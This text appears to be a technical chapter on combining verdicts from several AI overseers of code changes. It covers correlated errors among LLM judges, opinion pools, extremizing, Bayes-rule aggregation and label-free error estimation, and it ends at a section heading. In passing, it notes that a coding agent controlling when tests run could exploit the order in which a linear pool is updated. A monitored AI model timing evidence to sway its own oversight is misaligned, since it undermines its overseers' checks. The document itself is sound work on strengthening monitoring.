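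Good models tend to make the same mistakes, whoever develops them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. For the 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer, shared an architecture or were more accurate. Accuracy mattered more than the developer on the smaller leaderboard, while the developer and architecture mattered more on the larger one. Some of the agreement between accurate models could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark several models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

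Shared mistakes also distort how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues found that a single model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially ones from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. When Verga and colleagues ranked chatbots by GPT-4's verdicts, another version of GPT-4 came second, although people's votes had placed it fourth. Drawing the panel from several developers can reduce this favouritism, as can leaving out the model that produced the work and its close relatives. Neither step helps if models generally favour the way models write, because every judge then has the same bias.

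Even when mixing families does lower the correlation, overseers may go on missing the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two overseers both make an error as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and r is the correlation. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful changes both miss 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26, compared with 1% if their errors are independent. Reducing each monitor's own miss rate from 10% to 8%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would also give 3.3%.

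Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With a second type of classifier, mixing families again lowered the correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer who chooses a less accurate overseer for variety can easily make the panel worse overall.

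### Measuring correlation and choosing members

To measure correlation, a developer needs items with known answers that every overseer has assessed, and should measure it separately for harmful and harmless items. Suppose 10% of changes are harmful, and two monitors each miss 30% of the harmful changes and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones, erring independently within each group. If the developer pools all the changes, the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.15, because both monitors err more often on harmful changes.

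Suppose, then, that a developer has 200 changes known to be harmful and turns each overseer's probability into a flag with a cut-off. A misses 40 of the changes. The table compares three possible partners for A, with invented counts:

| Partner | Misses | Missed by both | Correlation with A | Share of A's misses it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 24 | 0.50 | 40% |
| C | 40 | 16 | 0.25 | 60% |
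| A fourth overseer | 50 | 12 | 0.06 | 70% |

A and B each miss 20% of the changes. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 4%, but they actually both miss 12%. Their correlation is the excess divided by the square root in the formula above, or (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.50. If B and C also share 16 misses, the average correlation among A, B and C is 0.33, and the three overseers are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.33) = 1.8 independent votes. C is a better second opinion for A than B is, although B and C are equally accurate. The fourth overseer catches even more of A's misses despite being less accurate. Before adding it, the developer should repeat the count on harmless changes, because an overseer that flags more of everything will also catch more of A's misses.

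*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs can't show how often the whole panel fails at once. With the counts for A, B and C, the number of changes that all three miss could be anything from 0 to 16, so the developer has to count those cases directly. The count can vary greatly by subject. In the same paper, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

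Kohli found that the effective number of votes stabilised after about 200 to 300 labelled items. But those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made over 60 errors on 200 items. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful changes would have to be tested on more than 1,200 of them to produce as many misses.

Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without labels. They show each overseer a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate queries. If two overseers accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because overseers that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as overseers that are both right. In text verdicts, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

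The most accurate overseers may not make the best panel, because the correlations between them also matter. In Kohli's panel, removing any one of six judges improved the majority vote on MNLI, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro improved it most, by 1.3 points. Li and colleagues took the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and searched for the best replacement of one or two members. The replacements raised a related measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Li and colleagues scored the new panels on the same items they had used to choose them, so a developer who tries this should measure the gain on a separate set of labelled items.

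## Averaging probabilities with opinion pools

Suppose the earlier checks have found no faulty overseer and no confusion about the question, but A, B and C still put the probability of harm at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The developer needs a single number to act on. An opinion pool is a rule that combines several probabilities into one. The two standard pools are both kinds of average. With equal weights they give similar results here, 0.633 and 0.675, but they respond very differently to extreme reports and to new evidence.

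### The linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean. If overseer i gives the claim X a probability Pᵢ(X) and has weight wᵢ, the pooled probability is

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X)

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. For the running example, this is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.633.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes sum to 1. For each outcome ω,

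P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

where c does the rescaling. The geometric mean for "harmful" is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.433, and for "harmless" it is the cube root of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.208. Dividing 0.433 by the sum of the two gives 0.675. For a yes/no claim, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. A and B are at 2.2, C is at −2.2, and the average of 0.73 corresponds to a probability of 0.675. Some developers use this pool without knowing it. As Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, point out, combining models by adding up their logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities) is logarithmic pooling.

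The pools come apart when C becomes more confident:

| C's report | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.675 |
| 0.01 | 0.603 | 0.483 |
| 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.302 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 |

C has only a third of the weight, so it can't pull the linear pool below 0.6. The logarithmic pool has no such floor. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1 to 0.001 is slightly larger than the distance between 0.9 and 0.1, so C's extra confidence moves the pool more than its original disagreement with A did. A report of exactly 0 acts as a veto, because it makes the pooled probability 0. With the costs in the running example, review has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of harm is between 0.03 and 0.70, so both pools lead to a review in the first three rows. In the last row, the logarithmic pool lets the change through, although two of the three overseers think it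 is probably harmful.

Lee and colleagues derive both pools by finding the pooled opinion that is closest on average to the individual ones. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on which opinion comes first. Measuring from the overseers to the pool gives the linear pool, and measuring from the pool to the overseers gives the logarithmic one. The logarithmic pool's veto arises because the divergence from the pool to an overseer is infinite if the pool gives any probability to an outcome that the overseer has ruled out.

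A veto is right if C has proof, for instance that the change only edits a comment. But a model that answers 0 may just have rounded down a small number, so developers need a policy for zeros. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, let the veto stand unless another model reports 1, in which case they return 0.5. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, keep pooled values at least one in a million away from 0 and 1. Applying that limit to C's report instead would change its 0 to 0.000001 and give a logarithmic pool of 0.041, while a limit of 0.01 would give 0.483. The limit can therefore affect the answer more than the choice of pool does. A sensible limit is the rate at which C is wrong when it is most confident.

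### Four properties of a good pool

Another way to choose a pooling rule is to list the properties it should have. In the table, F(P₁, …, Pₙ) is the pooled opinion, and Pᴸ is the opinion P updated on new evidence L by Bayes' rule.

| Property | In symbols | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement preserved | If P₁ = … = Pₙ = P, then F(P₁, …, Pₙ) = P | Yes | Yes |
| Event-by-event pooling | F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(X) depends only on X and on P₁(X), …, Pₙ(X) | Yes | Only with two outcomes |
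| Zero preservation | If P₁(X) = … = Pₙ(X) = 0, then F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(X) = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ | No | Yes |

Preserving agreement means that if all the overseers report the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities match them. Zero preservation is much weaker than a veto, since it applies only when every overseer reports 0.

Event-by-event pooling means that the pooled probability of harm depends only on what the overseers report about harm. The logarithmic pool loses this property when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose two overseers both give a change a 1/2 chance of being harmless. One gives sabotage 1/6 and an honest mistake 1/3, and the other swaps those two probabilities. These numbers come from a weather example by Elkin and Pettigrew. A logarithmic pool over the three outcomes gives "harmless" a probability of 0.515, although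 both overseers gave it 0.5. If the developer merges the two kinds of harm before pooling, the result is 0.5. Someone could therefore manipulate the result by changing how finely the outcomes are divided, and Dietrich and List count protection against this as a practical argument for pooling event by event.

A drawback of the linear pool is that it must give each overseer the same weight for every event, while a developer might want to trust one overseer more about security flaws and another more about data loss. Suppose the first overseer assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to a security flaw, data loss and no harm, and the second assigns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If each gets a weight of 0.8 in its own specialty and 0.2 in the other's, the pooled probabilities are 0.52, 0.52 and 0.2, which sum to 1.24 instead of 1.

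### Pooling before or after new evidence

External Bayesianity means that the pool gives the same answer whether the overseers update on a new piece of evidence before pooling or the developer updates the pooled opinion afterwards. Suppose that a test fails after the overseers have reported, and that this failure is twice as likely if the change is harmful. Updating the individual reports turns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.947, 0.947 and 0.182. The results are:

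| Pool | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.692 | 0.776 |
| Logarithmic | 0.806 | 0.806 |

The linear pool's two answers fall on either side of 0.70, so the order determines whether the developer requests a review or blocks the change. Dietrich and List warn that anyone who controls when information arrives could exploit this. A coding agent that chooses when to run the tests might have that control.

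The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian because its weights sum to 1. Updating multiplies each overseer's probability for an outcome by the same factor, L(ω). Pooling then raises those factors to the powers w₁, …, wₙ and multiplies them together, which gives L(ω) to the power of 1, the same factor as updating the pooled opinion once. External Bayesianity is a standard argument for the logarithmic pool in the literature reviewed in *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986).

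Elkin and Pettigrew aren't convinced that the linear pool's failure is a fault. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. One thinks it likely and the other thinks it unlikely. When both read in the newspaper that the horse won, the first has earned more weight. Pooling linearly first and then updating makes this adjustment. In the code example, suppose the test fails for 40% of harmful changes and 20% of harmless ones. A and B would have put the chance of a failure at 38%, and C at 22%. The 0.776 in the table is the linear pool of the updated reports when they are weighted in proportion to those predictions, with 0.388 each for A and B and 0.224 for C. On this view, the mistake is to keep the weights fixed after the evidence comes in. This defence is reasonable, but a single test result is a poor basis for reweighting overseers when the developer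 could consult a record of hundreds of past verdicts.

### Why no rule has every property

Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980, and McConway in 1981, that with three or more possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that preserve agreement and work event by event. Roughly, this is because probabilities of exclusive events have to add up. The probability the rule computes from the reports about sabotage, plus the one it computes from the reports about mistakes, must equal the one it computes from the reports about "sabotage or mistake". Only weighted sums add up this way and stay between 0 and 1, and preserving agreement requires the weights to sum to 1.

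Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool is always externally Bayesian only if it gives all the weight to one overseer. So with three or more outcomes, no rule can give weight to more than one overseer and also preserve agreement, be externally Bayesian, and calculate each event's probability using only the overseers' probabilities for that event.

Linear pooling can also fail to preserve judgments of independence. Suppose one overseer assigns each of two bugs a probability of 0.9, another assigns each 0.1, and both consider the bugs independent. The linear pool gives each bug a probability of 0.5 but gives both together 0.41 instead of 0.25, so the bugs are no longer independent. The logarithmic pool preserves independence here, though not in general. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool must preserve every such judgment, since some of them are accidental.

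The impossibility result matters less for a panel that answers a single yes/no question. With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool also works event by event, so it has all four properties in the table. The conflict returns when the overseers report on severity levels or several kinds of harm.

No equally neat theorem singles out the logarithmic pool. It is externally Bayesian, but Dietrich and List describe other rules that are too, with weights that vary with the reports in certain ways. Ruling these out requires extra technical axioms, which Dietrich and List don't find compelling in themselves. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025), however, uses the logarithmic pool to combine probability distributions from several language-model agents partly on the grounds that no other rule is externally Bayesian.

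### Shared and separate evidence

The properties are worth having only if they suit how the overseers formed their opinions. Dietrich and List argue that preserving agreement and external Bayesianity both make sense when everyone has the same information. If A, B and C had all read the same code and reported 0.9, there would be no reason to set the combined probability higher.

If the overseers have separate information, agreement should often make the pool more confident than any of its members. Suppose A ran the program, B searched it for known security flaws, and each then raised its probability of harm from the base rate of 10% to 90%. The two findings together make harm more likely than either does alone, but any weighted average of 90% and 90% is still 90%. External Bayesianity fails for a related reason. It assumes that every overseer receives the same new evidence, whereas overseers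 with private information may each receive a different piece, and the pool should then count all of them. The right method in that case is to multiply likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule does.

Even people with the same information can sometimes reinforce each other. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case by the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about a drug dose and an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence slightly, but most people think it should rise, because both doctors are unlikely to reach the same answer by mistake. How far it should rise depends on how independent their mistakes are, and so, in a panel, on the number of independent opinions.

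*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) compares the pools with an ideal Bayesian observer, who treats the reports as evidence and updates on them. If everyone starts from the same prior, under standard assumptions the logarithmic pool can match this observer, while the linear pool can do so only in trivial cases. Under certain further assumptions, the logarithmic pool is the only kind that matches. This is a stronger argument for the logarithmic pool than the axioms provide, but it holds only for a certain class of situations. To tell whether the argument applies to a panel, a developer has to know how the reports depend on the truth, and could then apply Bayes' rule directly.

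### Equal weights and the disagreement of peers

Philosophers have long debated disagreement between peers, meaning people with the same evidence and equal ability. In Christensen's best-known example, friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and regard the two answers as equally likely. Adam Elga's equal-weight view generalises this. If you thought beforehand that you and your friend were equally likely to judge a claim correctly, and then find that you disagree, you should give yourself a 50% chance of being the one who is right.

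If A and C are peers and exactly one of them has the right probability, the developer should use a linear pool with equal weights, which averages 0.9 and 0.1 to get 0.5. But the case of the two doctors shows that it is not always best to assume that one opinion is right and the other wrong.

The main objection to the equal-weight view is that it ignores the evidence the peers were judging. Thomas Kelly argues that the right response depends on all the evidence, both the original facts and the peer's disagreement, so one should sometimes change one's view a lot and sometimes hardly at all. In Jennifer Lackey's extreme example, a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and the sensible conclusion is that something is wrong with the colleague. Similarly, if C's written explanation describes a file that the change doesn't touch, the developer has learned something about C but very little about the change.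 A pool can't take this into account because it uses only the reported probabilities.

Unlike the diners, developers can measure whether two overseers are peers. They can also adjust the weights for shared errors. If A and B always make the same mistakes, the right weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and both pools give 0.5. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) warn in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* that the result of a logarithmic pool depends heavily on its weights.

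When the overseers belong to different companies, a developer may be unable to inspect them or rely on the confidence they state. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) have each model place a bet with its prediction, and use the bets as weights. They design the payouts so that a model does best by reporting its true probability and betting in proportion to its expected lead in score over the others. In their tests, this method predicted about as well as methods that learn the weights centrally.

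### Extremizing

An average of several cautious reports is itself cautious, even when the reports rest on separate evidence. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 0.5, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. Peng and colleagues cite two reasons from the forecasting literature for doing this: forecasters tend to report probabilities that are too close to 0.5, and each usually knows something the others don't.

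With a factor of 2, the logarithmic pool in the running example rises from 0.675 to 0.81. But 0.5 is the right starting point only if half of all changes are harmful. If three overseers each report 0.3 when the base rate is 10%, all of them have found some evidence of harm. Extremizing away from 0.5 with a factor of 2 would nevertheless lower their pooled probability from 0.3 to 0.16. For rare events, it makes more sense to push the average away from the base rate, by multiplying the distance between the average log-odds and the log-odds of the base rate. The choice of starting point has a large effect on the split panel:

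| Factor | Pushed away from 0.5 | Pushed away from a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

C accounts for the difference, because its report of 0.1 is strong evidence against harm if the prior is 0.5 but no evidence if the prior is already 0.1.

In the bottom row, the factor equals the number of overseers, which treats every report as separate evidence. This is badly wrong if the overseers share their evidence. Three overseers that read the same code and reach 0.8 by the same reasoning provide no more evidence than one of them, so the factor should be 1. If the overseers' evidence follows normal distributions of equal strength, with the same correlation r between every pair once the truth is known, the right factor is exactly the effective number of votes. Three overseers with a correlation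 of 0.5 therefore need a factor of 1.5. In practice, r is hard to measure because the correlation between errors in yes/no verdicts isn't the same as the correlation between the evidence behind them. Fitting the factor to past cases with known outcomes is usually easier.

Overconfident overseers call for a smaller extremizing factor. Tammet and colleagues show that if two overseers have independent evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence supports, the ordinary logarithmic pool is exactly right, because averaging halves the exaggerated log-odds. Many LLM judges are overconfident, so extremizing their reports without recalibrating them first may make them worse.

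### What the wrong pool costs

Tammet and colleagues also tested the rules in simulations where they knew how the reports arose and could calculate the correct probability. Each simulation had two sources and a yes/no question. They measured the cost of a rule in bits, by comparing a bettor who trusts the rule with one who knows the correct probabilities. Losing one bit means ending up with half as much money. The costs per question were:

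| How the reports arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each report answers a different reading of the question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled by overconfidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In the first setting, a question mentions "Cambridge" and nobody knows whether it means the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes answer is 0.3 on one reading and 0.8 on the other, and the readings are equally likely, the correct probability is the average, 0.55, which is what linear pooling gives. This is compatible with Dietrich and List's view that linear pooling can be justified only as a fair procedure, not as a way of finding the truth, because they assume that everyone is answering the same question. A developer who wrote the question can do better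 than averaging by saying which reading is meant.

In the second setting, these losses would leave a bettor who used the linear pool with about 54% as much money after ten questions as one who knew the correct probabilities. The logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss of the three rules in the table, so it is a reasonable default for a developer who doesn't know which setting applies, though a real panel may fit none of these settings.

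With two overseers, accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 would not show any of these differences. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports, the three rules always give results on the same side of 0.5, so they produce the same yes/no decision. With three reports the decisions can differ, as when reports of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 give 0.60 under the linear pool and 0.30 under the logarithmic pool. Even with two overseers, the rules can lead to different decisions at cut-offs that reflect real costs, such as 0.03 and 0.70 in the running example.

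### Learned weights

Peng and colleagues tested pools on real forecasts by 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. They arranged the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. In each group, they tested whether pooling the forecasts of two weaker models could match the accuracy of the best one. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0).

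| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so | Share of pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Logarithmic, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Linear, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The count of 11 groups overstates how well a rule performs, because it reflects the best of many pairs, chosen after the outcomes were known. The share of all pairs better indicates what a developer could expect from an arbitrary pair. By that measure, learning the weights helped far more than switching between the two pools with equal weights. Larger panels added little. With learned linear weights, 12 groups succeeded with three models, and 11 with four or five.

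The learned weights didn't have to sum to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were too high or too low overall. A control experiment suggests that correcting individual models this way doesn't generally explain the gains. A more serious concern is that some of the benchmark's questions come in related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in the first. Peng and colleagues randomly split these parts between the training and test data for the weights, which probably made the learned rules look somewhat better than they would on entirely new questions.

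### When errors share a bias

Learned weights can't remove an error that every overseer makes, and in some pools such an error leads to false certainty. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) analyses a logarithmic pool that gives every source a weight of 1, and so adds up their evidence instead of averaging it. If the sources' errors are independent and nothing else is known about the quantity being estimated, this pool is what Bayes' rule requires, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of sources. If the sources share a bias, the variance shrinks just as fast, but the estimate converges on the wrong value. The chance that the pool's stated range contains the truth then falls to zero as the number of sources grows.

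Suppose each overseer estimates the severity of a change with a random error of 2 points (one standard deviation), and all of them rate it 1 point too high on average. Averaging four overseers' estimates gives a standard deviation of 1 point, so the 95% range extends about 2 points either way and usually includes the true severity. Averaging 100 estimates gives a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The 95% range then extends only 0.4 points either way around a value that is about 1 point too high, so it almost always excludes the true severity.

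Zou and Liu found very large shared errors of this kind when they asked one Claude model and one Gemini model to estimate how strongly various features, such as those of a house, affect an outcome, such as its price. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Much of the shared error arose because the models misread the task in the same way, reporting the effect of each feature on its own instead of its effect with the other features held fixed. Estimating numerical effects is a different task from judging code, so correlations between overseers could be much lower.

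An ordinary logarithmic pool, whose weights sum to 1, would be as biased as the version with unit weights. But if the overseers are equally confident, the pool is only as confident as one overseer, however many there are.

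## Treating verdicts as evidence with Bayes' rule

An opinion pool averages the overseers' probabilities, whereas applying Bayes' rule means comparing how likely their particular reports would be if the change were harmful with how likely they would be if it were harmless. The decision analysts Robert Winkler and Peter Morris developed this approach for human experts from the late 1960s onwards. The decision maker starts with a prior probability and updates it on each expert's report, as they would on any other measurement.

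When the developer applies Bayes' rule, the number in a report matters only through how often the overseer gives it for harmful and for harmless changes. Suppose A reports a probability of harm of about 0.9 for 30% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. That report has a likelihood ratio of 6, so if 10% of changes are harmful, it implies a probability of only 0.40. A's overconfidence does no damage here because the developer relies on A's record rather than its stated confidence. With several overseers, the developer also needs to know how often their reports occur together.

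### Combining independent reports

The calculation is simple if the overseers are calibrated, know the same base rate and are conditionally independent. Let O be the odds that correspond to the base rate, and oᵢ the odds that correspond to overseer i's report. A calibrated report already includes the base rate, so oᵢ equals O times the likelihood ratio of the overseer's evidence. That likelihood ratio is therefore oᵢ / O. Conditional independence allows us to multiply the ratios:

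posterior odds = O × (o₁ / O) × … × (oₙ / O)

On the log-odds scale, this adds up the distances between the reports and the base rate, whereas a logarithmic pool averages the log-odds.

If half of all changes were harmful, O would be 1. Reports of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 from A, B and C would then give odds of 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9, or a probability of 0.90, because C's report would cancel one of the others. But in the running example only 10% of changes are harmful, so O is 1/9. A's and B's reports each have a likelihood ratio of 9 / (1/9) = 81. C's report equals the base rate, so its ratio is 1 and it is no evidence either way. The posterior odds are 1/9 × 81 × 81 = 729, a probability of 0.9986.

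| Assumption | Likelihood ratios of A, B and C | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Half of changes are harmful | 9, 9, 1/9 | 0.90 |
| 10% are harmful | 81, 81, 1 | 0.9986 |
| 10% are harmful, and B copies A | 81, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| 10% are harmful, but the overseers assumed half | 9, 9, 1/9 | 0.50 |

If the developer calibrated the overseers on a test set in which half the changes were harmful, the last row applies and the right action is a review. In the other rows, the right action is to block the change, although both opinion pools favoured a review.

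The figure of 0.9986 depends heavily on A and B making independent errors. Suppose each reports 0.9 for 40% of harmful changes and 0.49% of harmless ones, which gives the ratio of 81. With independent errors, both will report 0.9 for about one harmless change in 41,000. But if 10% of the harmless changes that fool A also fool B, their joint likelihood ratio falls from 6,561 to 324, and the probability of harm falls to 0.973. The change is then about 20 times as likely to be harmless, and a developer would need a very large test set to detect the overlap.

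C's report is uninformative only if C doesn't share errors with A and B. If the same things tend to trigger all three, C's not being triggered is evidence against harm. Extremizing away from the base rate accounted for this and gave 0.90 with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

### Updating on other people's credences

In 2016, the philosophers Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn, Hitchcock and Velasco proposed a similar rule for people who learn each other's credences, or degrees of belief. They suggested multiplying your own odds by the other person's. For the two doctors, who were 97% and 96% confident, this gives 99.87%, which is higher than either doctor's confidence. Easwaran and his co-authors call this effect synergy and count it as an advantage over averaging.

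Their rule agrees with Bayes' rule if the likelihood ratio of a report equals its odds, as it does for calibrated, independent reports when the prior is 50%. It gives 0.90 for the split panel whatever the base rate, because it always treats 0.5 as the neutral report. This makes it unsuitable for rare harms. For the earlier case of three reports of 0.3 and a base rate of 10%, the formula above gives 0.86 if the overseers are independent, while multiplying their odds gives 0.07.

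Multiplying also goes wrong if the evidence behind a report is already in the calculation. *Change My View?* (2026), in a review of the debate over peer disagreement, describes Thomas Kelly's worry that treating a peer's judgment as further evidence may count the same facts twice if you already have the evidence on which it was based. A developer would make this mistake by updating on a failed test and then multiplying in a report from an overseer that had read the test results. One solution is to measure how informative the overseer's reports are among changes that fail the test.

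### How much weight a vote should get

Many overseers return only a label. Suppose a judge is right with probability p, whether the change is harmful or harmless. A vote for "harmful" has a likelihood ratio of p / (1 − p), and a vote for "harmless" has the inverse. If the votes are conditionally independent, we can multiply these ratios, or add their logarithms:

log posterior odds = log prior odds ± log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) ± … ± log(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

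with a plus sign for each vote for "harmful" and a minus sign for each vote for "harmless". The best weight for a vote is therefore log(p / (1 − p)).

A judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9 = 2.20. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a weight of log 1.5 = 0.41, so three of them have a total weight of only 1.22. If all three disagree with the better judge and the prior is even, the better judge has a 73% chance of being right. It would take six of the weaker judges to outweigh the better one. Using accuracies as weights would wrongly favor the three weaker judges, since three times 0.6 is more than 0.9. A simple majority of the four judges, with a coin toss to break ties, would be right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the best judge alone.

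Most overseers differ in accuracy between harmful and harmless items, so a flag and a pass need different weights. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the general formula. If a judge flags a share α of harmful items and passes a share β of harmless ones, a flag adds log(α / (1 − β)) to the log-odds of harm and a pass adds log((1 − α) / β). For the monitor in Claude Code, a block adds 5.3 and an "allow" subtracts 1.8.

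Votes also discard each judge's confidence. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Count Evidence, Not Sentences*, found that this lowered accuracy in a related task, where a language model classified the opinions in long social media posts one sentence at a time. Suppose one sentence gives a probability of 0.99 that the author supports a policy and five others give 0.4. A majority vote and an average would both conclude that the author doesn't support it, but multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.93 that the author does. Because language models' probabilities are unreliable, Wu and colleagues also shrink the log-odds, especially for uncertain sentences, keeping 92% of the log-odds for a probability of 0.99 and 3% for 0.4. On 8,358 Chinese and English posts, their rule was 4.5 percentage points more accurate, averaged over five models, than the best of direct classification, majority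 voting and averaging.

For rare harms, shrinking towards 0.5 has the same flaw as extremizing away from it. When the base rate is 10%, a calibrated report of 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 9, but this rule would give it no weight.

### Estimating error rates without labels

These weights require each judge's error rates, which developers normally measure on labelled items. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates them from the votes alone:

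1. Guess the answer to each item by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how common each answer is and how often each judge gives each verdict when that answer is correct.
3. Use these rates in Bayes' rule to calculate new probabilities for the answers to each item.
4. Recalculate the rates from these probabilities. An item with an 80% chance of being harmful counts as 0.8 of a harmful item and 0.2 of a harmless one.
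5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three judges vote on 100 code changes, half of them harmful, and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. All three agree on 60 changes. F alone dissents on 5, G alone on 10 and H alone on 25. The estimates develop as follows:

| Round | Accuracy of F | Accuracy of G | Accuracy of H | Chance that G and H are right when F dissents |
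|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 59% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 88.8% | 71.9% | 51% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 47% |
| Final | 98.3% | 86.2% | 70.7% | 21% |

The method starts with the majority's answer on the five changes where F dissents and ends with F's.

This works because the judges' agreement rates carry information about their accuracies. If F and G have accuracies p and q and are conditionally independent, they agree with probability a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or equivalently 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Three judges form three pairs, which give three such equations for the three unknown accuracies. Replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p satisfies the same equations, so the method also has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. Independence matters because the method attributes F and G's agreement to accuracy even when they often agree because they make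 the same mistakes.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found a severe case of this. She had 13 agents, built on five small models, answer 160 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Six agents used the same Llama model and were right 43% to 49% of the time, while four used Qwen models and were right 76% to 83% of the time. A majority vote was right on 62.4% of questions and Dawid–Skene on 50.0%. The six Llama agents agreed with each other so often that Dawid–Skene rated them the most reliable, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of questions. The same software beat majority voting by 99.2% to 97.8% on simulated agents with independent errors, so the shared errors caused its poor result on MMLU. Dawid–Skene also helped little with Kohli's nine judges.

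One remedy is to divide each agent's weight by the number of agents built on the same model, so that six copies count as about one vote. With this change, Berti-Equille's version of the method was right on 71.6% of the questions. But the discount usually helps only when the largest group of agents sharing a model is weaker than the rest. Among random smaller panels on MMLU, it beat majority voting in 98% of such cases, but lost in 84% of cases where the largest group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille tested two statistics for telling these situations apart without labels, and neither was reliable.

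On three of the four benchmarks, picking the agent with the best score on 20 labelled questions beat every combination rule tested. This method was 80.5% accurate on MMLU. These agents differed greatly in accuracy, though, which made the best one easy to find. A developer with closely matched overseers would need more labels.

### Ratings on an ordered scale

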